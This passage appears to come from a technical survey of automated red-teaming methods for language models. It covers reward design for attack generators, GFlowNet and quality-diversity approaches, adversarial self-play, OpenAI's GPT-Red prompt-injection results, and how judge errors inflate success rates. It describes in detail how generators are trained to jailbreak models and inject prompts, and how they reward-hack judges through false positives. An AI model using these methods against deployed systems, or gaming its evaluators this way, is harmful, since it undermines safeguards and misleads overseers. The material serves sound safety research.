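Hong and colleagues first tested the method on the film-review task described earlier. CRT's prompts drew toxic text about as often as those from ordinary reinforcement learning, and were more varied in wording and meaning. Against instruction-following models, CRT also drew more toxic replies, probably because a generator that keeps exploring eventually finds stronger prompts. Rewarding variety in the target's replies rather than in the prompts worked less well, since a repeated prompt can still produce a new reply.

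The reward for new meanings fades during training. The average above equals $-e(x)\cdot\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of all past embeddings, so the reward depends on the history only through $\mu$. Once the generator finds a prompt whose embedding points away from $\mu$, it can keep repeating that prompt. After 100,000 prompts, another 100 copies change the prompt's average similarity to the history by at most 0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1.

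In DiveR-CT, Zhao and colleagues compare a prompt only with its $k$ nearest neighbours in the memory, $N_k(x)$:

$$B_{\text{near}}(x)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x'\in N_k(x)}e(x)\cdot e(x').$$

Once the history contains $k$ copies of a prompt, the prompt's $k$ nearest neighbours are all copies of itself, so it earns the lowest possible reward however long the history is. The benefit was probably modest, since the earlier comparison suggests that most of DiveR-CT's advantage over CRT comes from its constraints.

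Novelty rewards also reinforce new prompts that don't work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says automated red-teaming usually either repeats known strategies or produces novel attacks that fail. To exclude failed attacks from their evaluation, Hong and colleagues measure variety only among prompts whose replies exceed a toxicity threshold. They say an ideal method would find all effective prompts, but their measurements cover only those CRT found.

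Those numbers also cover every prompt written during training. The generator could write one kind of prompt early in training and another kind later, so the full set would look varied even though the generator was narrow at every moment. This is fine for a tester who keeps all the prompts, but one who keeps only the finished generator may get much less variety.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

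Instead of adding a bonus to the maximum, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, stop looking for a maximum. They train the generator as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which aims to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. A prompt with half the reward of the best one should then appear half as often, where ordinary training would eventually abandon it. The reward is

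$$R(x)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log J(x,y)\big]\Big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The first factor measures how toxic the replies are, and the second measures how natural the prompt is. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how sharply each factor favours high scores.

Suppose three equally natural prompts always get replies that the judge scores at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55. With $\beta=1$, the generator should write them 44%, 29% and 27% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the shares are about 98%, 2% and 1%, so the generator again repeats one prompt almost every time.

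Averaging the logarithm of the score also penalises unreliable prompts heavily. If a prompt's replies score 0.99 half the time and 0.001 otherwise, its expected harm is about 0.5, but the first factor is only 0.03 at $\beta=1$. Sampling prompts in proportion to reward is therefore not the same as sampling them in proportion to expected harm.

To train the generator, Lee and colleagues minimise the squared error

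$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi_\theta(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2,$$

where $Z$ is a learned number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is zero for every prompt only when $\pi_\theta(x)=R(x)/Z$.

With $\gamma=1$, this target distribution is the KL-penalised optimum derived earlier, for a reward equal to the average log score, but training approaches it differently. A KL-penalised objective loses very little when the generator neglects three out of four equally good prompts. The flow-network loss, by contrast, can be computed on any prompt, including one that the generator produced long ago and has since stopped producing. If that prompt's probability is now a thousand times too low, the loss on it is $(\ln 1000)^2\approx48$, and training pushes the probability back up.

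That helps the generator retain prompts only after it has found them. Zhao and colleagues object that the method depends on a starting collection of 3,003 hand-curated toxic prompts and gives no incentive to search for kinds of attack outside it. Lee and colleagues do add some exploration by sampling half of the fresh prompts at a randomly chosen temperature, which makes unusual prompts more likely but doesn't direct the search towards anything in particular.

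They also found the balance between toxicity and naturalness hard to set. Three prompts in their paper got nearly perfect toxicity scores, but their natural log-probabilities under the reference model were about −83, −88 and −26. All three are readable sentences, and the last is just shorter. At $\gamma=1$, the shortest prompt would appear more than $10^{24}$ times as often as either of the others.

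Their solution is a second round of training. They collect every prompt from the first round that passes minimum thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the collection. This takes less than 5% of the total training time. Because every collected prompt counts equally, the method comes close to the set version of the attack problem, but the set is limited to prompts found in the first round.

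Lee and colleagues report that, against five targets, their prompts were more varied and effective than those of other methods, and that many also worked on models they hadn't trained against. When they fine-tuned a target to refuse their prompts, it also resisted attacks from other trained generators. This is limited evidence of coverage, because it suggests that their prompts included, or at least resembled, much of what the other generators had found.

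### Choosing the kinds of attack first

Beutel and colleagues split the job in two. A language model first lists many different goals, or extracts them from an existing dataset of harmful requests, and reinforcement learning then trains the generator to achieve them. Each goal comes with its own yes-or-no question for a judge, such as whether the reply explains how to launder money. For unsafe content, the success part of the reward is

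$$r=\tfrac12\,P(\text{yes}\mid g,y)+\tfrac12\,M(y),$$

where $M$ is the score from a general moderation model. For prompt injection, they use only the judge's answer to the question.

A generator that repeats its best prompt for each of 200 goals can write up to 200 different prompts that all use the same tactic. Beutel and colleagues found roughly this problem in the first version of their method. It scored well on the usual measures of variety because the goals differed, but when they read the attacks, they found that the generator often relied on a small set of tactics.

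Beutel and colleagues then let the generator make several attempts at the same goal in a row. Each attempt is conditioned on the earlier ones and receives a higher reward if it both succeeds and differs from them. The reward measures difference mainly in style and tactics, so changing the subject isn't enough. They found that this increased variety further while the attacks remained effective, though they acknowledge that diversity is hard to define. Coverage can be measured as the share of listed goals achieved, but this misses any kind of harm that the language model left off the list.

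Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, specify the tactics in advance as well. They draw a grid with 14 categories of harm along one side and 11 styles of attack along the other, which makes 154 cells. The generator receives a category $c$ and a style $s$, and its reward is

$$r(c,s,x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(c\mid x,y)\,P(s\mid x)\,J(x,y)\big].$$

Because the three reward factors multiply, a successful prompt in the wrong style gets almost no reward. The method divides the styles among four generators and, every few hundred steps, reassigns each style to a generator that already uses it often. It stores attacks for each cell separately so that easy attacks don't crowd out the rest.

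The table shows the percentage of cells each method filled. "Fine-tuning only" means training on example attacks, with no reinforcement learning. REINFORCE here means ordinary training on the judge's score with a KL penalty.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 60 | 69 | 73 |
| Fine-tuning only, with the cell named in the instruction | 75 | 83 | 82 |
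| REINFORCE | 58 | 58 | 68 |
| Flow network | 74 | 75 | 80 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96 | 98 | 98 |

REINFORCE filled fewer cells of the grid than the fine-tuned generator it appears to have started from, so training on reward reduced its coverage. Naming the desired cell in the instruction, without reinforcement learning, did at least as well as the flow network. A fair amount of the variety may therefore be missing because the instructions don't ask for it.

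Wang and colleagues call this percentage coverage. Unlike a similarity score, it has a fixed denominator, but a cell counts as filled if any prompt lands in it, even one that the target handled safely. They also add up the highest toxicity score in each cell. Dividing that total by the number of filled cells gives averages of about 0.69 for their method and 0.70 for the flow network on Llama, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen. The method's advantage is filling more cells, with prompts of about the same strength.

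Only their generators trained on the grid that the test uses, which gives their method an advantage in the comparison. To check whether the result depended on the model that labels styles, they had a different model relabel the attacks. The total score on Llama fell from 102 to 96, still well above the flow network's 72. They leave open how much a different list of styles would change the results. And a single strong prompt fills a cell, even if the cell contains many other ways to attack the target.

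### From a maximum to a minimax

All the methods so far attack a fixed target, so a prompt that works once goes on earning reward unless the designer steps in. The alternative is to patch the target. With $\phi$ for the target's weights, the problem changes from

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T(\cdot\mid x)}\big[J(x,y)\big]$$

to

$$\min_\phi\,\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[J(x,y)\big].$$

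The generator still wants the highest success rate, but the target now adjusts to make that rate as low as possible.

This can make variety optimal. Suppose the shop's bot has two weaknesses and can guard against only one at a time. If the generator always uses the first, the bot guards against it and the success rate is zero. The generator's best strategy is to use each half the time, which gives a 50% success rate whichever weakness the bot guards against. If the bot were fixed and both weaknesses stayed open, the generator would have no reason to mix them.

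Outsiders with black-box access can't retrain the target, so only developers and people experimenting on open models can use this remedy. A novelty reward is, in a sense, the outsider's substitute. Both methods reduce the generator's reward for an old attack, but a novelty reward does so by measuring similarity to earlier attacks, while retraining the target makes the reward depend on whether the attack still works.

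**Active Attacks** alternates between training the generator and training the target. After a period of ordinary generator training, it fine-tunes the target to refuse the attacks found so far. It then resets the generator to its original weights, which removes what it learned in earlier rounds, and trains it again. It collects the successful prompts from every round. Each generator may still collapse onto an easy kind of attack, but the next one has to find a different kind because the target has been trained to refuse the earlier ones.

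In one of the most useful tests of what a generator misses, *Active Attacks* trained one target to refuse the prompts of an ordinary flow network and another to refuse those of a flow network trained with Active Attacks. Each generator then attacked the target trained on the other's prompts. The ordinary network succeeded 0.07% of the time and the Active Attacks network 31.28%, though the latter used about 6% more computation. The ordinary network evidently missed a great deal that Active Attacks found, and there is little sign that Active Attacks missed much that the ordinary network found.

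In a broader test, four target models were fine-tuned on each method's prompts and then attacked by a range of generators. The table gives the average percentage of attacks they resisted.

| Source of the training prompts | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.6 |
| REINFORCE | 81.5 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 82.9 |
| Flow network | 91.0 |
| Flow network with Active Attacks | 99.7 |

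The novelty reward added 1.4 points to REINFORCE, less than the variation between runs. It may have produced prompts that looked different without exposing many new weaknesses. Sampling in proportion to reward helped more, and changing the target brought resistance close to 100%.

These tests come closer to measuring coverage than similarity scores do, but they measure it only relative to other generators. If every generator misses the same weakness, the table won't show it. Fine-tuning can also teach a target to refuse attacks that were not in its training set, or to refuse too often, and either would make the collection look more complete than it was.

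**Self-RedTeam**, from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), trains a single model as attacker and defender at the same time. The model first plays the attacker, rewriting a harmful or harmless request, and then plays the defender, replying to it. The defender earns points for a harmless reply, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and loses points for the opposite. This part of the attacker's score is the defender's score with the sign reversed. A separate reward encourages the attacker to keep harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

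The paper proves a guarantee for a simplified version of this game. Let the score $r(x,y)$ run from −1 to 1, with negative values for unsafe replies, and suppose a plain refusal always scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's expected score is at least 0 on every prompt. The defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so its overall score at equilibrium can't be negative. If its expected score on some prompt were negative, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, which equilibrium rules out.

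The guarantee is only as good as the reward model used to judge safety, and real training may never reach an equilibrium. A defender that refuses everything would also satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also gives the attacker no lasting reason to vary its prompts. Once no prompt can push the defender's score below 0, the attacker can do equally well by repeating any prompt that holds the score to 0. Any variety has to come from the attacker and defender adapting to each other before that point.

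In the experiments, training the attacker and defender together produced attacks that were 21.8% more varied, as measured by sentence embeddings, than training the attacker against a fixed defender. The attacks on the fixed defender were scattered at first but later gathered into a few clusters, even though the attacker received 1,000 different requests. The embedding measure covers only the prompts the attacker wrote, so it can't show how many kinds of successful attack the attacker missed.

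### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red uses the same idea at far larger scale, with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. It attacks a whole population of defenders, most often through prompt injection. Let $V=1$ if an attack obeys the rules of the scenario, $A=1$ if it achieves its goal, and $C=1$ if the defender completes the user's original task, with each being 0 otherwise. OpenAI describes the rewards in words, but for attacks hidden in documents or tool outputs they come to roughly

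$$r_{\text{attacker}}=V\,A,\qquad r_{\text{defender}}=(1-A)\,C.$$

If the defender ignores the attack but also fails to do its job, neither side earns anything. The game is therefore not a strict minimax, which is useful because a defender can't win by refusing everything. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it.

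Each scenario has its own threat model, which sets what counts as success and what GPT-Red may change, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a local file. GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text that it may edit. OpenAI describes its limited trial attacks on the defender as black-box access, but GPT-Red often receives token probabilities too, which strict black-box access would not include. Programs and language models reject attacks that break the rules.

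OpenAI found in early runs that an attacker facing a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, even when that defender was also training. Adding many defenders, each robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to probe for each one's weaknesses. OpenAI also trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so the attacker must have been doing more than repeating one universal attack. Training only the attacker produced generators that were more prone to collapse and worse against unfamiliar defenders.

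Training against changing defenders also seems to have led the attacker to find new kinds of attack. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning, appeared only later. The attacker seems to have kept its earlier skills, since later versions were nearly always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender.

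OpenAI reports that in a replica of a public prompt-injection contest against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Some of its advantage comes from trying drafts on the target, since an untrained GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it couldn't do this and did considerably better when it could. OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

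The 84% measures coverage of scenarios. A scenario counts as covered if GPT-Red finds one successful attack, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the attacks that would succeed in that scenario it found. OpenAI assesses the diversity of attacks within a scenario by reading them, and describes it as strong.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In held-out environments, GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in just 0.05% of all attempts. (A direct injection puts the attack in the conversation itself instead of a document or web page.) This shows that training fixed nearly all of the weaknesses GPT-Red still targets in that setting. The success rate doesn't measure how well the model resists direct injections that GPT-Red doesn't write.

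Results on indirect injections were less complete. OpenAI kept some attacks and scenarios out of GPT-5.6's training, including the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks and every task in which an agent writes software. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test, although grading errors may make a perfect score impossible. It also resisted every human-written attack from the public contest, after OpenAI corrected one grading mistake. The human-written attacks are a useful check on what GPT-Red might have missed, but a fairly easy one, since human testers had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against the much weaker GPT-5.1.

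## Does a higher judge score mean more real harm?

A generator that trains on a judge's score learns from the judge's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. Its success rate can therefore rise because the target does more harm, or because the judge makes more errors in the attacker's favour.

### Real harm and its stand-ins

The tester cares about real harm, such as the shop losing money or a reply that would help someone commit a crime. For most goals, no program can measure this harm, and the judge's score is an estimate based on the text of the reply. Many older attacks use a cruder estimate, the probability that the target's reply opens with an agreeing phrase. AdvPrompter's loss is an estimate of this kind.

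In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared these stand-ins directly. ECHO is a search method that edits a harmful request a few words at a time and keeps the highest-scoring versions. They ran the same search with four different scores, against Llama 2 7B on 100 goals. Two judges not used in the search then assessed the replies: StrongREJECT, which gives a score from 0 to 1, and the yes-or-no classifier from the HarmBench benchmark.

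| Score that guided the search | Average StrongREJECT score | HarmBench success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.06 | 1% |
| Share of the request's main words found in the reply | 0.10 | 2% |
| Probability of an agreeing opening | 0.25 | 8% |
| Harmfulness of the whole reply | 0.79 | 59% |

The harmfulness score came from a small model trained on 29,744 replies to imitate the average verdict of three larger models. It did far better than the score for an agreeing opening, even though that score used the target's token probabilities. Judging the whole reply is clearly the better guide, but this doesn't show that the harmfulness score matches real harm, because judges also made the final assessment.

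### How training selects for a judge's errors

For a judge that answers yes or no, expected harm as defined earlier breaks down exactly into

$$h_g(x)=\Pr(\text{real harm})+\Pr(\text{false positive})-\Pr(\text{missed harm}).$$

The judge can flag a harmless reply as harmful (a false positive) or pass a harmful one (missed harm). A false positive raises the generator's score as much as a real success does, so optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce. Missed harm doesn't raise the score, so optimisation doesn't favour attacks that lead to it.

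Suppose the shop's tester uses a language model to judge whether the bot granted a forbidden discount. Message A gets a real discount 20% of the time, and the judge always counts it as a success. Message B never gets one, but it leads the bot to describe what a 50% discount would save, and the judge wrongly counts this as a real offer 40% of the time. A generator that writes each message half the time has a measured success rate of 30% and a real one of 10%. Training on the judge's score pushes the generator towards writing only B, which raises the measured rate to 40% and lowers the real rate to zero.

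A judge's score can rise without any increase in real harm, even if the judge is accurate on ordinary replies, because training rewards the generator for producing unusual replies that the judge scores too highly. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* reports that Aegis, one of the judges considered for training IHO, counted empty replies as successful attacks. Two versions of Llama Guard gave high scores to the toxic gibberish that the circuit breakers defence produces in place of a harmful answer. A generator trained with any of these judges could have scored well by getting the target to write nothing useful. Because IHO repeatedly trains on its own best-scoring prompts, the paper warns that such an error could grow from one cycle to the next. IHO uses StrongREJECT partly because its rubric also grades how specific and convincing a reply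 is, so empty or incoherent text scores near zero.

### False positives over many attempts

Even a small error rate matters when a tester counts a goal as achieved after one success in many attempts. Suppose a target never produces anything harmful, and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its replies, independently each time. The chance of at least one flag in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-0.005)^n.$$

If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 5% in 10 attempts, 39% in 100 and 92% in 512, the number that the IHO experiments allow for each goal. In a test with 100 goals and 512 attempts at each, a target that never gives a harmful reply would therefore appear to fail on about 92 goals. For that number to fall to five, the judge could wrongly flag only about one reply in 10,000.

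In practice, the judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it misreads replies on only five of the 100 goals, more attempts can't produce false successes on the other 95. But the calculation shows why a method that sends more prompts can look stronger without eliciting any more harm.

### Checking judges against people

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. The attacks were based on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. Labels ran from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves, and paid workers who had passed a short test labelled the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

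To save effort, human raters labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. They judged 1,437 of these, or 22%, to be harmful. The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts, but its description of the ratings fits this reading. The share depends on the mix of attacks, so it isn't a general error rate for StrongREJECT.

They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Average accuracy was below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% on a larger Gemma model's replies.

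These near-chance accuracy figures cover only replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful. The filter removed nearly all the plain refusals, which judges easily classify correctly, so accuracy on everything a target writes would be much higher. Still, flagged replies determine the reported success rate, and a generator trained on a judge produces more of them.

Judge errors most affected best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply a judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks. Schwinn and colleagues then multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful, and best-of-N fell to the lowest. Because best-of-N trains nothing, its false positives come only from the number of attempts.

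They also found no clear rise in human-rated harm as attacks were optimised. They labelled only flagged replies, so this result concerns how harmful those replies were. An attack could still improve by getting flagged replies more often.

Wu and colleagues got a very different result when they checked ECHO. Two annotators, who couldn't see the automatic scores, rated 200 replies from two models. Their ratings matched the HarmBench classifier's on 94.5% and 91.5% of replies, and each other's on 95%. The success rate was 71% by the classifier's ratings, and 70.5% and 72.5% by the annotators'.

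The difference probably comes mostly from the samples. Wu and colleagues checked the single best reply for each goal, including failures, while Schwinn and colleagues checked only replies that another judge had flagged, many of them from attacks that distort the text. A judge's accuracy on one attack is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and testers need to label some replies from the attack they are evaluating. ECHO's human check doesn't cover its main results, which count a goal as achieved if any of 25 saved replies succeeds. On Qwen2.5-7B, the HarmBench success rate was 72% with one reply per goal and 89% with 25, but more replies also give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

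Human labels are also only an estimate of harm. Schwinn and colleagues asked whether the target had complied, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful.

### Did IHO's gains survive a human check?

The IHO paper includes a smaller human study with one annotator, who was also an author. The annotator saw the goal and the target's reply, but not which attack or defence was used, and marked each reply as harmful or not. The replies were a random sample of those that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8, with about 100 for each combination of attack and target, or all of them if there were fewer. With only one annotator, the study can't measure how often people would disagree.

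The paper's most quoted finding is that automated judges can overstate success by up to 213%. That figure comes from testing the untrained generator that IHO started from against circuit breakers. StrongREJECT gave it a success rate of 36.7% (22 of 60 goals). The generator had produced only 65 flagged replies, so the annotator labelled all of them, and the rate fell to 11.7% (7 of 60). Because the generator was untrained, training on the judge can't have caused the overstatement. The generator had made many attempts, as best-of-N does.

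For the other combinations, the paper estimates a corrected success rate from the labelled sample. If $\hat p$ is the estimated precision, $G$ is the number of goals and $K_g$ is the number of flagged replies for goal $g$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\big[1-(1-\hat p)^{K_g}\big].$$

Each term is the chance that at least one flagged reply for that goal is really harmful. With a precision of 0.3, a goal with one flagged reply adds 0.3 to the sum and a goal with ten adds 0.97. Schwinn and colleagues' simpler correction, which multiplies the success rate by precision, would give 0.3 for either goal.

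The two corrections differ because the IHO formula treats each flagged reply as an independent chance of real harm. If the judge wrongly flags ten replies to one goal for the same reason, the formula still counts that goal as almost certainly achieved. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varies considerably between behaviours, so the formula probably somewhat overestimates the success of attacks that produce many flagged replies. The IHO paper acknowledges that precision may vary between goals and that errors may be correlated. It also notes that the formula can underestimate harm, because estimating precision from a sample lowers the result on average and the formula ignores harmful replies that scored below 0.8.

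Success rates fell after correction, especially against circuit breakers. IHO still did clearly better than its untrained starting point and considerably better than the strongest competing attack, and its success rate against the commercial model GLM-5.3-Flash stayed high. So training on StrongREJECT seems to have increased real harm, though by less than StrongREJECT scores suggest.

### Using thresholds

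If a higher score doesn't reliably mean greater harm, one response is to stop rewarding the generator for raising the score above a set minimum. DiveR-CT does this, and Zhao and colleagues report that putting more weight on maximising the score made over-optimisation worse. But a minimum can't remove false positives that score above it. In the shop example, message B would still count as a success whenever the judge misclassified the bot's reply as an offer.

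Another option is to use a stricter threshold for success, as the IHO experiments do by counting only scores above 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, IHO succeeded on at least 98% of its training goals against each of the eight targets in the main comparison. With 0.8, the rates ranged from 35% to 88%. The stricter threshold must also exclude some responses that are harmful but milder, so the lower rates don't just correct for the judge's errors.

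No threshold can reliably separate harmful replies from harmless ones if the judge ranks them badly. A standard measure of ranking is the chance that a random harmful reply scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Schwinn and colleagues found values from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, for the judge JailJudge on flagged replies from Llama 3.1 8B. The lowest value was for the attack by Geisler and colleagues that directly optimises a judge's score.

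### Adding a second judge

A tester can also evaluate the generator with a judge that wasn't used in training. Attacks that only fooled the training judge should then no longer count as successes. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains a generator for multi-turn attacks, describes reward hacking as a fundamental challenge. It uses GPT-4o as a separate judge at test time and adds a human evaluation.

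The IHO paper does the same with the HarmBench classifier. The table shows success rates within 512 attempts on the 40 held-out goals, before and after training. StrongREJECT was the judge during training.

| Target | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% → 90% | 90% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% → 97% | 95% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with PolyGuard | 30% → 65% | 65% → 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% → 80% | 88% → 88% |
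| Circuit breakers | 25% → 72% | 50% → 60% |
| Circuit breakers with PolyGuard | 20% → 57% | 30% → 35% |
| Latent adversarial training | 23% → 45% | 33% → 53% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 23% → 53% | 28% → 53% |

The average gain is about 33 percentage points on StrongREJECT and 10 on HarmBench, partly because HarmBench's rates for the undefended models were already close to 100%. For the two models with adversarial training, which were fine-tuned to resist attacks, most of the gain on StrongREJECT also appears on HarmBench. For circuit breakers most of it does not, even though HarmBench's rate had plenty of room to rise.

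The paper also reports a broader measure, which averages success over all score thresholds and all numbers of attempts up to 512. The average gains are much closer on this measure, at 18 points for StrongREJECT and 13 for HarmBench. Circuit breakers is still the exception, with gains of 22 points for StrongREJECT and 5 for HarmBench. The gibberish it produces may be especially hard to judge, or IHO may have learned more of StrongREJECT's errors there.

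The main weakness of a second judge is that it may share the first one's errors. Schwinn and colleagues found behaviours on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. They also picked out replies that all but one of the judges had misclassified and tested the remaining judge on them. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall but only 17% to 30% accurate on these replies. Humans may have mislabelled some of the replies, but that is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Averaging several judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings either.

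### Training without a strong evaluator

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* assumes that no good judge is available during training. The reward comes from the model-written rubrics described earlier, and the researchers save the best evaluators for the final test so the generator can't learn their mistakes. These evaluators are detectors from *garak*, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models. Most are short programs that look for patterns in the reply.

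On the 15 kinds of goal used in training, the generator's success rate rose from 34% to 85%, measured by a larger judge with the same rubrics. On six new kinds of goal, where the detectors measured success, it rose from 21% to 29%. A version trained against a different target reached 38%. The smaller gain doesn't show how much of the 85% was judge error, because both the goals and the method of measurement changed. For some new goals, the success rate was zero before and after training because the automatically written instructions no longer matched what the detector was built to detect.

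The researchers found little reward hacking with the rubrics and attribute this to the variety of goals and the detailed instructions. They had seen more of it in earlier experiments that used a single detector as the reward. The malware detector in those experiments consistently checked whether the reply contained code, so a generator could satisfy it by getting the target to write any program, even a harmless one.

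### Success that a program can check

A program is more reliable when it can check what the target did instead of what the target wrote. For example, an attack might ask the shop's bot to repeat a made-up discount code. A program that searches the reply for a code would wrongly count this as a success, but one that checks the shop's order system would find that no new code had been issued.

When the target system uses tools, a judge can check what an attack made it do. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a red-teaming agent whose judges inspect the state of the simulated environment after each attack. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) use similar checks to train a generator called Slingshot. Slingshot has no tools and can only talk to its target, an AI assistant with tools for email, banking, travel and workplace chat. An attack succeeds if the assistant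 carries out the prohibited tool calls with the right details, or if a specified piece of sensitive information leaks.

Slingshot was trained on 70 tasks and tested on 41 harder ones, with 100 attempts at each. It succeeded 67.0% of the time, while the same model before training succeeded 1.7% of the time, even when given instructions on how to attack. The chance of at least one success within ten attempts rose from 15% to 80%. Repeated attempts don't inflate this figure the way they do with an unreliable judge, because a harmless conversation can't trigger the success check by sounding harmful.

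Part of the gap over the baseline comes from task selection, since the researchers chose test tasks on which an untrained attacker had succeeded at most 6% of the time. On other targets, the gap also depends on how the baseline is prompted. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single-turn version of Slingshot succeeded 56% of the time without further training. The untrained model succeeded 28% of the time with instructions on how to attack, but 41% with a plain description of the task.

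The training reward still includes a judge:

$$r=(S+Q)\,P_{\text{quit}}\,P_{\text{refusal}}\,P_{\text{gibberish}}.$$

$S$ is 1 if the environment confirms success and 0 otherwise. $Q$ is a language model's score from 0 to 1 for how coherent the attack's strategy is, whether or not it works. The other factors reduce the reward if the assistant ends the conversation, the judge detects a refusal, or the attack is gibberish. A coherent attack that fails without a refusal can therefore receive a reward of up to 1, as much as a successful attack with no coherence. Slingshot could have learned to raise $Q$ without succeeding more often, but that wouldn't have raised its reported success rate, which counts only $S$. Without $Q$ in the reward, it still succeeded 58.5% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the coherence score.

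A checked tool call proves that an action took place, but people still have to decide which actions are harmful. Nellessen and Kachman wrote tasks that the assistant could perform but would normally refuse, so their measure depends on how well they chose those tasks. They also tested in only one simulated environment. Many other attack goals produce nothing that a program can check. The harm from persuasive misinformation or dangerous medical advice depends on how the text would affect a reader, so testers have to rely on judges and human labels.

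## What does a generator's success rate say about the target?

If a generator's prompt gets the shop's bot to issue a forbidden discount code, and someone confirms that the code is real, the bot has a weakness, however many later attempts fail. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise how researchers compare success rates, but they exempt this use of red-teaming as a type of "existence proof". Repeating the prompt helps measure how reliably it works. If it succeeds in ten out of ten fresh attempts, its true success rate is at least 74%, with 95% confidence, and the target's worst case must be at least as bad as this prompt.

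Failures support a much narrower conclusion. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 independent attempts at one goal and none succeeds. If its true success rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.003. So the generator's own success rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But that rate is only the left-hand side of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid g)}\big[h_g(x)\big]\le\max_x h_g(x).$$

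Any lower bound on the left side also holds for the right side, but an upper bound on the left doesn't limit the right. For example, a generator that writes only in English provides no evidence about messages in Welsh. The difference between the two sides is the amortisation gap for that goal, and a tester who sees only failures can't tell whether the gap is close to 0 or 1.

Spreading the attempts over many goals weakens the conclusion further. If the generator fails ten times on each of 100 goals, its average success rate is still below 0.3%, but its rate on any one goal could be as high as 26%.

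Using several attacks raises the lower bound on the target's failure rate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which concerns image classifiers, recommends taking the best attack for each image instead of the attack with the best average. If one generator achieves 50 goals out of 100 and another achieves 40, including 30 that the first missed, the target fails on at least 80.

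### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

The main benchmark in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* shows how much the choice of attack affects the success rate. The table gives percentage success rates on the 60 training goals for six of the attacks, against Llama 3 8B and two defended versions of it. Each attack gets 512 target replies per goal, and the StrongREJECT threshold for success is 0.8.

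| Attack | No defence | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, a gradient-guided search | 53 | 0 | 10 |
| PAIR, with 512 attempts | 33 | 5 | 5 |
| Best-of-N | 73 | 5 | 0 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 72 | 13 | 22 |
| IHO's generator before training | 58 | 32 | 17 |
| IHO | 73 | 62 | 55 |

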